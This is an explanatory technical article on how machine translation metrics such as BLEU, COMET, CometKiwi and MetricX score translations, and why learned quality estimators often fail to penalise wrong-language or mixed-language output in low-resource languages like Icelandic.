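# What learned machine translation metrics miss: mixed-language output in low-resource languages

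## How translations are scored and selected automatically

Many machine translation (MT) systems now generate several candidate translations of a sentence, score each one with a second program and deliver the candidate with the highest score. When little data is available for the requested language, that candidate may be in the wrong language. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* that it could be fluent Chinese when the user had asked for Icelandic.

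In machine translation, the *source* is the text to translate, the *hypothesis* is the machine's translation, and the *reference* is a human translation of the source, used for comparison.

### Counting overlap with a reference

The older scoring programs are string metrics, which measure how much text the hypothesis and the reference share. BLEU (2002) counts matching n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Take the reference "the guards opened the gates" and the hypothesis "the guards opened the gate". Four of the hypothesis's five single words occur in the reference, as do three of its four word pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word runs. BLEU is the geometric mean of those four fractions, here about 0.67, with a deduction when the hypothesis is shorter than the reference. Papers usually report the score multiplied by 100, in this case as 67.

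One missing letter is an expensive mistake on that count. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, combined runs of one to six characters with single words and word pairs. The metric computes precision *P* (the share of the hypothesis's n-grams that occur in the reference) and recall *R* (the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the hypothesis), averages each over all the n-gram lengths, and combines them:

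$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision. In the example of the guards and their gate, *P* is about 0.94 and *R* about 0.91, and chrF++ is roughly 91 out of 100. Because chrF++ penalizes differences in word endings only lightly, it suits heavily inflected languages such as Icelandic.

Both metrics fail on paraphrase. "The sentries unlocked the entrance" is a decent rendering, but its plain BLEU score is zero because it shares no word pair with the reference. A Chinese translation of the sentence would also score zero, on both BLEU and chrF++, because it has no characters in common with the English. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that string metrics thus penalise output in the wrong language almost by accident, most heavily when the script differs.

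### Human ratings and the WMT campaign

People remain the standard against which researchers judge any metric, and they rate translations under several protocols. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe the main three:

- **Direct assessment (DA).** A rater, usually not a professional, gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. DA is cheap and noisy, and its ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs.
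- **Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).** A professional translator marks each error and its severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a sentence with two major errors and three minor ones scores 13. Zero is perfect; the scale traditionally stopped at 25. Public MQM ratings exist for only a handful of pairs, mostly among large languages.
- **Error Span Annotation (ESA).** An expert marks errors and severities as in MQM, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

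A fourth protocol, XSTS (cross-lingual semantic textual similarity), is used mainly in work on low-resource languages. Bilingual raters judge on a five-point scale how closely the translation matches the source in meaning, and pay much less attention to style.

Most of the public ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers release new test texts, research groups and companies submit translations, and human raters score a portion of them. In a parallel contest, entrants score the same translations with automatic metrics, and the organisers measure how closely those scores agree with the human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the 2025 raters were professionals and used ESA for all but two of the language pairs they assessed. The ratings are also used to train learned metrics, so WMT's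 choice of languages partly determines which languages a metric has human judgements for.

### Learned metrics and quality estimators

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give a translation. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) argued for learned metrics on the grounds that neural translation systems had stopped translating word by word, so overlap with a single reference no longer gave an accurate estimate of quality.

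COMET shows the usual construction. It starts from XLM-R, a multilingual encoder: a network that has learned from text in about a hundred languages by filling in masked words, and that converts any passage into vectors of numbers. COMET passes the source, the hypothesis and the reference through this encoder separately and averages the word vectors of each into a single sentence vector, giving *s*, *h* and *r*. It then combines them into one long vector,

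$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element and the bars mark absolute differences. The products and differences register how far the hypothesis lies from the source and from the reference in the encoder's space. A small feed-forward network turns *x* into a single score, and training adjusts the whole model to shrink the squared difference between that score and the human one.

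COMET needs a reference translation, which nobody has when a user types in a new sentence. A quality estimator (QE) scores a translation without one. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) joined the source and hypothesis into one encoder input and trained the model to predict the human rating from that input alone. They trained it first on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, about 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs, and then on data specific to quality estimation. They tried XLM-R and two other encoders. The version that most later experiments use is built on InfoXLM, a variant of XLM-R, according to the documentation of the *COMET* software package from Unbabel, the company behind both metrics. The package also contains xCOMET, a larger model that also marks the passages it classifies as errors.

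Google's MetricX family takes the same approach with different components. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) started from the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder. They gave it the source, hypothesis and reference as one labelled string, and trained it first on DA ratings and then on a mixture of mostly MQM ratings. Some training examples lacked the reference, so the same model can work as either a reference-based metric or a quality estimator. The 2025 successor to MetricX-24 replaces mT5 with Gemma 3, Google's open-weights language model.

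| Metric | Kind | Compares the hypothesis with | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF++ | String | Reference | 0 to 100, 100 best |
| COMET | Learned | Source and reference | 0 to 1, 1 best |
| xCOMET | Learned | Source, with or without reference | 0 to 1, 1 best |
| CometKiwi | Learned, QE | Source | 0 to 1, 1 best |
| MetricX-24 | Learned | Source, reference or both | 0 to 25, 0 best |

MetricX scores are misread the most. MetricX predicts an error total, so lower is better, but many papers print it with a minus sign so that higher is better in every column. Tan and colleagues, for example, report that a small model's English–Chinese score went from −3.50 to −2.58, which is an improvement. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead rescales the score as 1 − MetricX/25, which would turn those two values into 0.86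 and 0.90. Papers also often multiply COMET and xCOMET scores by 100.

Worthless translations score well above 0 on the COMET scale, although Unbabel describes a score near 0 as no better than random chance. Zouhar and colleagues submitted empty lines as translations and got average COMET scores between 0.34 and 0.39, depending on the language pair. Human-written sentences unrelated to the source averaged between 0.33 and 0.43, while a real system scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on the same test. A score of 0.35 is therefore close to the practical minimum and does not mean that a third of the meaning survived.

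### Choosing among candidates

A language model that samples its words at random will translate the same sentence differently each time. Best-of-N exploits this. The system samples *N* candidates *y*₁ to *y*<sub>N</sub> for a source *x*, scores each with a quality estimator *Q*, and keeps the highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} Q(x, y_i)$$

Selection depends only on how *Q* ranks the candidates for one source, so a scale with a raised floor does no harm in itself. The gains are large when the estimator is reliable. Tan and colleagues had four bilingual annotators rate 50 English–Japanese segments per model size under ESA. The mean rating of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 45.7 with a single sample to 62.2 when CometKiwi picked from 1,024 candidates. However, a larger *N* also increases the chance of drawing a candidate that *Q* overrates, and the rule will select that candidate if its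 score is the highest.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the candidates to judge one another. Each takes a turn as the hypothesis while the rest stand in for references, and the system keeps the one with the highest average score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} U(y_i, y_j)$$

The utility *U* can be any reference-based metric, such as COMET or chrF++. MBR favors candidates that resemble many of the others. This offers some protection against a single stray candidate in Chinese, at least when *U* counts characters, but none if most of the candidates share the fault. MBR also takes much more computation than best-of-N. For a thousand candidates, it needs 999,000 comparisons, while best-of-N needs a thousand scores. For long lists, Unbabel provides an option that first discards the weaker candidates with a quality estimator.

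Selecting output by quality estimation or MBR is common enough in competitions to distort rankings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use these methods, and says that the human ranking will supersede it.

### Mixed languages and low-resource languages

Bilingual people often alternate between their languages within a conversation or a sentence. Linguists call this code-switching, and *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pervasive feature of multilingual communication. A translator may be right to code-switch if the source text does or if the readers write that way.

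MT papers have borrowed the term "code-switching" to describe output that switches into a language nobody requested. Clearer names are *mixed-language output*, for a translation that contains unrequested stretches of another language, and *wrong-language output*, for one that is wholly or almost wholly in another language, including a source returned untranslated. Tan and colleagues, who use the term "severe code-switching", give an example of each. One candidate switches from Icelandic to Chinese mid-sentence and later returns to Icelandic; another is in Chinese from its third letter onwards. The two faults differ in degree. Names, quotations and established loanwords count as neither.

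"Low-resource" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a shortage of any of three kinds of data. The translation system needs text in the language, preferably with translations. The metric's encoder needs text in the language to form useful vectors, and the metric itself needs human ratings of translations into the language. A language can have plenty of one kind and little of another. Zouhar and colleagues tabulate WMT ratings for Inuktitut, for example, but it is missing from Unbabel's list of the languages that XLM-R covers. Welsh is on that list but has no ratings in the table.

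Icelandic is the main case in the selection experiments. The Qwen2.5 models that Tan and colleagues used write it badly, and much of the smaller models' output is not Icelandic at all. The quality estimator in that experiment, the 2022 CometKiwi, has an encoder that covers Icelandic, but it was apparently never trained on human ratings of Icelandic translations. Unbabel gives its training data as WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020 and the MLQE-PE corpus. The WMT ratings include Icelandic only from 2021, and MLQE-PE contains none.

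Ibrahim and colleagues ran nine quality estimators on professional translations in 41,412 language directions, all of which a good estimator should score highly. They found that scores were markedly higher when a model's documentation listed the target language. This gap is likely to matter more as evaluation reaches smaller languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new target languages that include Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. None of the three is on the XLM-R list, and Unbabel's documentation calls results for uncovered languages unreliable.

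## What the design and training of metrics leave out

In the Icelandic experiment, Tan and colleagues named the target language in their prompt to the translation model, but CometKiwi, which chose among the candidates, did not have the target language as an input. Its score *Q*(*x*, *y*) uses only the source *x* and the hypothesis *y*, although whether *y* is a good translation also depends on the requested language *t*. A fluent Chinese sentence should get full marks if *t* is Chinese and none if *t* is Icelandic, but *Q*(*x*, *y*) is the same in both cases.

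More ratings of the usual kind would not help. A model that minimises squared error approaches the average human rating *h* for its input. When the input omits *t*, that average runs over every request that could have led to the pair:

$$Q^*(x,y)=\sum_t P(t\mid x,y)\;\mathbb{E}[\,h\mid x,y,t\,]$$

*P* is the frequency of each request in the training data. If the rated systems nearly always answered in the requested language, almost all the weight is on the case where *t* is the language of *y*. For a Chinese *y*, the ideal estimator therefore predicts the rating that someone who had asked for Chinese would give. This conclusion is derived from that one assumption about the training data.

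CometKiwi's input includes the hypothesis, which shows what language it is in, but doesn't specify which language was requested. Zouhar and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they call the metric inherently unable to distinguish output languages because it takes no reference. Their argument covers only output that would be correct if another language had been requested. A sentence that starts in Icelandic and ends in Chinese is wrong for practically any request, as is an English copy of an English source, and an estimator could in principle learn to penalise both from the source *x* and hypothesis *y* alone.

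Existing estimators often do not take the target language as an input. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English sentence about gymnastics that was to be translated into Chinese. The missing input explains why MetricX gave a Korean translation a low error score of 2.36 out of 25, but not why it gave an English rewording of the source 3.08.

### How a shared encoder hides the language

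The encoder is probably part of the explanation. XLM-R uses one vocabulary and one set of weights for all its languages, and sentences with the same meaning tend to get similar vectors whatever their language. InfoXLM, CometKiwi's usual encoder, is designed to strengthen this tendency. One of its training objectives makes the vectors for a sentence and its translation more similar than those for unrelated sentences. This similarity lets a metric trained on ratings for some languages produce sensible scores for others.

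It also makes the language of a hypothesis easy to ignore. As a rough sketch, suppose that a sentence vector is the sum of a meaning part *m* and a language part ℓ. An English source and two perfect translations then have the vectors

$$s = m+\ell_{en}, \qquad h_{is} = m+\ell_{is}, \qquad h_{zh} = m+\ell_{zh}$$

COMET computes the difference |*h* − *s*|. The meaning cancels for both translations, which leaves |ℓ<sub>is</sub> − ℓ<sub>en</sub>| for the Icelandic and |ℓ<sub>zh</sub> − ℓ<sub>en</sub>| for the Chinese. Every translation in the training data, even an excellent one, leaves a similar remainder because it is in a different language from its source. The remainder therefore predicts little about the rating. Training pushes the scoring network to discount it and respond to differences in meaning, but neither of these hypotheses differs in meaning from the source. CometKiwi encodes source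 and hypothesis together, so it has no separate sentence vectors to subtract, but training also pushes it to discount the difference in language and respond to meaning.

Real vectors do not split this neatly, and the step from encoder to score is an inference. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support for it in *Omnilingual MT*, which describes a Meta translation system for 1,600 languages. They multiplied each metric's score by a language identification program's confidence score for the requested language. This improved agreement with human raters for all seven reference-free metrics they tried. Two of the seven measure only the similarity between source and hypothesis vectors in a space designed to align languages, so they are about as close as a real metric comes to the sketch.

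### Why a reference helps only partly

An Icelandic reference contains the missing information. In the sketch, |*h* − *r*| is close to zero for the Icelandic hypothesis and equals |ℓ<sub>zh</sub> − ℓ<sub>is</sub>| for the Chinese one, so a metric could use the difference. In practice, according to Alastruey and colleagues, metrics often fail to detect the wrong language even when given a correct reference. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) warns that COMET may give a high score to Russian output when the request was for Ukrainian.

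COMET depends much more on the reference than on the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took translations known to be good and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example in the same language pair. For English–German, the average COMET score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the wrong source and to 0.38 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score more than ten times as much on average as replacing the source, and it had the larger effect in 99.54% of examples.

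But those replacement references were still in the right language and differed only in meaning. The experiment shows that COMET depends heavily on the reference's meaning, but not whether it responds to the reference's language. There is reason to expect a weak response. If hypothesis and reference share a language in almost all the training data, the language part of |*h* − *r*| is almost always near zero, and the network doesn't learn from the ratings what a large value implies. Its response to a large value is then a by-product of how the encoder arranges languages. This would fit Zouhar and colleagues' finding that COMET penalises a hypothesis in a related language much less than one in a distant language.

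### Naming the language in the input

The obvious fix is to add the target language *t* to the input, and at least two learned metrics do this. For *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) fine-tuned language models on pairs of translations of the same source, training them to give a higher score to the translation that human raters had preferred. The input names both languages. In the larger versions, the input is a request to translate the source into the named target language, followed by the hypothesis as the answer.

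The language label was not enough. Tan and Monz tested the 9-billion-parameter version of ReMedy on ACES, a challenge set of correct and incorrect translations that includes wrong-language items. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the metric rates the correct translation higher only half the time. ReMedy scored 0.31 with a reference and 0.04 without one. The second score means roughly 52 correct choices in 100. CometKiwi scored −0.36, but the two metrics differ in too many ways to attribute ReMedy's higher score to the language label.

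Tan and Monz attribute the weak result to wrong-language translations still having the right meaning, and propose synthetic training data as a remedy. ReMedy's training method points to a more specific cause. If both translations in a training pair are in the requested language, the language label matches both and cannot help predict which one the raters preferred. Such pairs therefore don't teach the model to check the label against the text.

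MetricX-25 also labels the source and target languages, and adds the country where a language has several major varieties, as in "English (United Kingdom)". Juraska and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid false alarms. They wanted the metric to recognise when it is appropriate to leave source text untranslated, and not to treat a translation between two dialects as largely untranslated. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) notes that Google did not release the model. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the label also helps MetricX-25 catch Chinese in place of Icelandic.

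### The missing examples

These arguments all depend on the assumption that the rated translations are nearly always in the right language. This is reasonable because WMT entrants have good reason to remove gross failures before submitting, so most of the mistakes in the rated data are subtle.

Zouhar and colleagues tested how metrics behave outside that range. CometKiwi gave empty German–English translations an average score of 0.54, higher than the 0.45 it gave fluent English sentences unrelated to the source. For 8 of 550 sources, the empty translation scored higher than a real system's translation. The researchers think COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations. Shuffling the words of unrelated German sentences lowered their average COMET score from 0.37 to 0.24, but doing the same in Chinese lowered it only from 0.43 to 0.42.

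Juraska and colleagues tested the remedy with MetricX-24, altering existing WMT examples to create seven types of synthetic training data, each with a fixed or calculated error score. They built a test set in the same way and measured how often the metric ranked an altered example correctly against its original. The accuracies below are for the hybrid model with a reference, and compare a version whose final training stage used only MQM ratings with one that also used synthetic data.

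| Synthetic type | How the team made the hypothesis | Error score | Accuracy without → with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | An empty string | 25 | 51.4% → 94.1% |
| Gibberish | Random words from references in the target language | 25 | 99.9% → 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated | Another reference in the same language | 25 | 81.0% → 99.1% |
| Undertranslation | One sentence, or 20–80% of the words, removed | 5–25 | 68.8% → 96.3% |
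| Duplication | The translation printed twice | 25 | 87.6% → 94.4% |
| Missing punctuation | The final mark removed | 1 | 83.7% → 85.0% |
| Matches the reference | The reference itself | 0 | 76.0% → 79.9% |

The team left the duplication examples out of training because the models learned to recognise duplication without them. The final stage of training used only one synthetic example of each type for every 5,000 ordinary ones. The large gains on empty, unrelated and truncated text are good evidence that missing examples had caused those failures. Performance on punctuation hardly improved, perhaps because the original references were imperfect and the penalty was so small.

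None of the seven types is wrong-language or mixed-language text. The recipes for gibberish and unrelated sentences specify the target language, so even the examples with the worst possible score are in the right language. MetricX-25 reuses this data, so although it has the language label, it has no synthetic examples in which the label and the text disagree, as far as its published recipe shows.

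Such examples would not be hard to make. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for comparing metrics across languages, includes "untranslated" errors. To create one, a language model selects a word or phrase in a good translation and replaces it with the corresponding words from the source. Training on similar examples could presumably make a metric penalise mixed-language output, although the punctuation result shows that synthetic data does not always work.

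Examples alone cannot teach an estimator that computes only *Q*(*x*, *y*) to penalize wrong-language output. The same English source and Chinese hypothesis would appear in the training data with a perfect score when Chinese was requested and with the worst score when Icelandic was requested. The model could only learn a score in between, which would underrate good Chinese translations. It needs both the target-language label and examples in which that label determines the score.

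### Thin coverage of languages

The gaps so far affect every language, but metrics also learn little about what a good translation into a low-resource language looks like. Alastruey and colleagues trained their quality estimator, BLASER 3, on 1.6 million examples in 204 translation directions, pooling ratings from six human evaluation protocols. That collection is unusually broad, yet Ibrahim and colleagues scored 41,412 directions, about 200 times as many.

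Concentrating on the scarce MQM ratings can also make a metric less accurate for languages they don't cover. MetricX-24 learned from MQM ratings in four directions: English to German, Russian and Chinese, and Chinese to English. When Juraska and colleagues switched a model's training from DA ratings to MQM ratings alone, its accuracy in ranking English–Czech systems fell from 87.6% to 82.9%. They largely reversed such losses by mixing one DA rating with every four MQM ratings. Czech is a well-resourced language with plenty of DA ratings to add, but many smaller languages lack them.

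The encoder, or the language model used in its place, also affects a metric's scores. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, all nine estimators scored the professional translations higher when the model's documented coverage included only the target language than when it included only the source. ReMedy's average was 0.72 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. In 18.3% of all translation directions, none of the nine gave the professional translations an average score above 0.5. Documented coverage is a rough proxy for what a model has learned. Because the study includes no bad translations, it can't show that metrics overvalue bad text, only that they undervalue good text in small languages.

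If a metric scores good sentences in one language too low, that alone can make a selection rule pick the wrong candidate when candidates differ in language. If a decent Icelandic sentence scores 0.5 because the metric handles Icelandic poorly, the rule will choose a Chinese candidate that scores 0.8 over it. This is an inference, and Tan and colleagues' published example does not demonstrate it. In that example, the nearly all-Chinese candidate scored 0.80. The candidates without Chinese scored below 0.37, but they were mostly nonsense, so their low scores were correct.

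### Learned language averages

Metrics also learn the typical rating of each translation direction. In the WMT data up to 2023, Zouhar and colleagues found that average human DA scores ran from 0.51 for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali. These averages depend on which systems entered, how hard the language pair was and who rated the translations. A model trained to minimise squared error will use them anyway, because predicting the average for a direction reduces error when the evidence about a particular sentence is weak.

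To test this, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET several times, each time removing the best- or worst-rated quarter of the examples in one direction. They then scored the same set of translations with every version:

| Ratings removed before training | English–German score | English–Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Worst quarter of English–German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Best quarter of English–German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
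| Worst quarter of English–Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Best quarter of English–Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

The translations were identical, so the score changes come from training alone. Removing the worst English–German ratings from the training data raised the German score from 0.770 to 0.790 and did not change the Chinese score. COMET must therefore retain some information about which language it is scoring. It uses that information to estimate how good translations in that direction usually are, but it cannot check whether the language is the one requested, because its input doesn't specify that. The separation between languages is imperfect, since removing the worst Chinese ratings also raised the German score, to 0.783.

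If a metric raises or lowers all scores in one language by the same amount, the ranking can change only when the list includes a candidate in another language. Human ratings averaged 0.67 for English–Icelandic and 0.78 for English–Chinese, so a metric trained on both might well favour a Chinese candidate over an Icelandic one from the start. Nobody has measured how much of that gap would carry over into a metric's scores, and the shifts in the retraining test were only about 0.02.

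Language averages are also unlikely to explain the Icelandic failure in particular. CometKiwi apparently had no Icelandic ratings to learn an average from. *XQ-MEval*, which compares scores across languages at matched quality levels, found pronounced inconsistencies in MetricX but fairly similar score ranges in CometKiwi.

### How a prompted language model differs

A general-purpose language model can also grade translations by following a written instruction, without being trained on ratings. This approach is often called GEMBA-style prompting, after GEMBA, an early version that used GPT-4. Marmonier and colleagues, for example, asked ten models to score translations from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses a prompt that includes the name of the target language and instructs the model to give error types and an explanation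 as well as a score.

ReMedy would have had to learn from its rating data that a mismatch between a language's name and the text is an error, and that data probably contained no examples. A general-purpose model has already learned from ordinary text what "Icelandic" refers to, and has practised following instructions that name languages. It could therefore notice a mismatch without any rated examples. This is an inference from the models' design, and it does not establish that general-purpose models reliably notice mismatches.

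The wording of the prompt also matters. *Beyond Scalar Scores* includes an "untranslated" category in its error list, but defines it as a source word or phrase that the translation omits. The list doesn't mention text left in the source language or written in a third one, so a model would have to classify a Chinese passage as "mistranslation", "fluency error" or "other". Asking the model directly whether the whole translation is in Icelandic would be a fairer test of what it can detect.

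A prompt also does not give a model knowledge of a language it has barely encountered. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, the small language model Qwen3-4B gave professional translations an average score of 0.65 for language pairs where its documentation covered only the target language, and 0.41 where it covered only the source. Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as one of their judges, but ran a separate language identification program to catch wrong-language output. They gave any translation that failed this check the minimum score, as they did for xCOMET and MetricX.

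## Tests with translations deliberately put in the wrong language

If a metric has learned to give more weight to meaning than to language, it should score an accurate translation into the wrong language above an inaccurate one into the right language. Zouhar and colleagues tested this on COMET-22, the 2022 reference-based version of COMET. One online system at WMT 2023 had translated the same 2,075 English segments into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Zouhar and colleagues scored each set of translations as if the request had been for one of the other languages. For comparison, they scored empty lines and fluent sentences in the requested language that were unrelated to the source.

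| Hypothesis | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation into Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation into Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentences in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

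In the Russian column, empty lines score 0.316, which is the practical minimum, so the useful range runs from there to 0.853. Replacing the Russian translation with Ukrainian lowers the score by about a tenth of that range. Chinese lowers it by 59% of the range, and fluent Russian on another subject by 73%. COMET-22 is therefore sensitive to the language of a hypothesis, but less than to its meaning. The Chinese text scores higher than the irrelevant Russian, even though someone who reads only Russian would get nothing from the Chinese.

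A score of 0.797 would not look suspicious in a table of results, because the same system averaged 0.803 for its Chinese–English translations, which were in the right language.

The penalty also depends on which language replaces which. The score drops by 0.317 when Chinese replaces Russian, but by only 0.207 when Russian replaces Chinese. The scripts are equally different in both cases, so script alone cannot explain the penalty.

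### Choosing between a right and a wrong language

ACES, the challenge set on which ReMedy did poorly, shows how often a metric would rank the wrong language first, which averages like these don't show. Its wrong-language items pair a machine translation into the requested language with a professional translation into a related one (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022). When the request is for Spanish, for example, the metric has to score a Spanish machine translation above a professional Catalan one. The 2,000 items cover Spanish and Catalan, Czech and Polish, and Hindi and Marathi, with each language in turn as the target. Another 1,300 items test untranslated text, either a copy of the whole source or a single word or phrase left over from it.

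The score is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where *C* is the number of items on which the metric scores the good translation higher and *D* is the number of all other items, including ties. The share of correct choices is (1 + τ)/2. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in a second paper on *ACES*, compared 33 metrics, including these:

| Metric | Uses a reference | τ, wrong language | Correct choices per 100 | τ, untranslated |
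|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 0.693 | 85 | 0.781 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.660 | 83 | 0.353 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.078 | 54 | 0.718 |
| xCOMET (ensemble) | Yes | −0.423 | 29 | 0.379 |
| MetricX-23 | Yes | −0.486 | 26 | 0.473 |
| CometKiwi | No | −0.307 | 35 | −0.105 |
| CometKiwi-XL | No | −0.380 | 31 | 0.239 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | No | −0.537 | 23 | 0.414 |
| MetricX-23-QE | No | −0.702 | 15 | 0.379 |

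CometKiwi does far better when both translations are in the requested language. For *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026), two translation experts inserted single errors into professional Greek translations. CometKiwi scored the correct version higher in 1,748 of 1,850 pairs (94.49%). It did so in over 99% of the pairs with a changed negation or an omission, but in 72% of those with a wrong date or time.

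The two results are not directly comparable, because the ACES items favour the wrong language. The translation in the wrong language is professional, while the one in the right language is machine-generated and may contain mistakes. An estimator that measured quality perfectly but had no information about the requested language would rate the professional Catalan higher nearly every time and score close to −1. Amrhein and colleagues expected reference-free metrics to behave this way. A metric can therefore get a very low score by measuring quality accurately while ignoring which language was requested, which may be why the larger CometKiwi models do worse than the small one.

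That explanation does not apply to xCOMET and MetricX-23, which had a reference in the requested language and were still right less than 30% of the time. COMET-22 was right about half the time. This is consistent with the swap test, where switching to a related language lowered COMET-22 scores by only a few hundredths of a point. The higher quality of a professional translation over a machine translation could easily offset a drop that small.

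Training data seems to matter too. In 2022, Amrhein and colleagues tested early versions of MetricX, all of which used a reference translation. The smaller model scored 0.521 on the wrong-language items after training on DA ratings alone, and −0.126 after training on both DA and MQM ratings. With the same addition, the larger model's score fell from 0.250 to −0.321. Perhaps MQM's focus on individual errors makes a model more responsive to the differences in quality that favour the wrong answer here.

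Comparing scores between years is risky. COMET-22 scored −0.318 in 2022 and 0.078 in 2023, although both papers describe it as the same combination of models. CometKiwi's score of −0.307 also differs from the −0.36 that Tan and Monz reported.

As CometKiwi's model size increased, its score on untranslated text rose from −0.105 to 0.414, while its wrong-language score fell. This fits the fact that an estimator can recognise a copied source without knowing which language was requested. XLsimQE, a reference-free metric trained to score the similarity between source and hypothesis vectors, reached only −0.694 on untranslated text. A copied source has the same vector as the original, so the metric treats it as a perfect match.

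Prompting a general-purpose model did not solve the problem either. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, scored −0.150 on the wrong-language items. However, ACES counts ties as failures, which lowers the score of any metric that rates many translations the same.

### Sentences mixed by hand

ACES has few mixed-language items, and its wrong-language items confound language with translation quality. *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) avoids both problems but uses only ten English news segments, for which WMT had two human translations into German and one into Spanish. One German translation served as the reference, the other as the correct hypothesis, and the Spanish translation as the wrong-language hypothesis.

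The researchers made the mixed versions by replacing parts of the Spanish with the corresponding parts of the second German translation. One, which a reader who knows both languages can follow, begins "El año pasado, prognostizierte das Weltwirtschaftsforum que harían falta cinco Generationen" ("Last year, the World Economic Forum forecast that it would take five generations").

The table gives the number of segments, out of ten, on which a metric scored the first version at least as high as the second.

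| Metric | Uses a reference | German vs. mixed | German vs. Spanish | Mixed vs. Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| MetricX-24 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| xCOMET | Yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| GEMBA-ESA | No | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MetricX-24-QE | No | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| xCOMET-QE | No | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| CometKiwi | No | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| XLsimMqm | No | 2 | 1 | 0 |

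When both translations were written by people, a German reference was enough for COMET-22, MetricX-24 and xCOMET to score the German one higher for all ten segments. CometKiwi, which isn't given the requested language, did so for only four, about what chance would give.

MetricX-24-QE got all ten right without a reference, but it can't have done so by checking for the requested language, because its input doesn't specify the target language either. It would have scored the German higher even if the request had been for Spanish. It may score German higher in general, since the MQM ratings it was trained on include English–German but not English–Spanish. Running the test in reverse would check this, but that requires a second human translation into Spanish, which Knowles and colleagues did not have.

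Most of the learned metrics ranked the mixed text last, below a text entirely in Spanish, even though the requested language was German. CometKiwi put the mixed text below the Spanish in nine cases out of ten. In a parallel test with Spanish as the requested language and German as the wrong one, it put the mixed text below the German in seven out of ten. Switching languages in the middle of a sentence apparently lowers the score whichever language the user wanted, while a clean translation into one wrong language often isn't penalized. This is expected from an estimator that doesn't take the target language as an input. A selection system with only these two faulty candidates would usually deliver the one entirely in the wrong language.

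GEMBA-ESA, another prompted metric, succeeded in every case in its row of the table, but ties count as successes here. In a separate test of eight Spanish terms that differ between Spain and Latin America, it gave both variants 100 in seven cases, so some of its successes in the table may also be ties. It did worse on another language pair, Japanese–Chinese, where it scored a mixture of Chinese, English and Japanese below plain English in each of five segments.

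Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, ran a larger version of the Japanese–Chinese test. They took 18 English news segments that WMT had translated into Japanese and Chinese, and used the Japanese as the source, the Chinese as the reference and the original English as the wrong-language hypothesis. An author fluent in English and Chinese wrote the mixed versions by hand, keeping the full meaning and trying to make them resemble natural code-switching. There was no second Chinese translation to serve as a correct hypothesis, so the test compares only the mixed and wrong-language versions.

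CometKiwi scored the English above the mixture in 17 of the 18 segments, as did UvA-MT, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the translation. Two other reference-free metrics scored the mixture higher, mr7.2.1 (a prompted version of Gemma 3) in all 18 segments and Polycand-2 (based on COMET) in 17. Polycand-2 also receives two other systems' translations of the same source. If those are in Chinese, they indicate the language the user wanted, which could explain Polycand-2's result.

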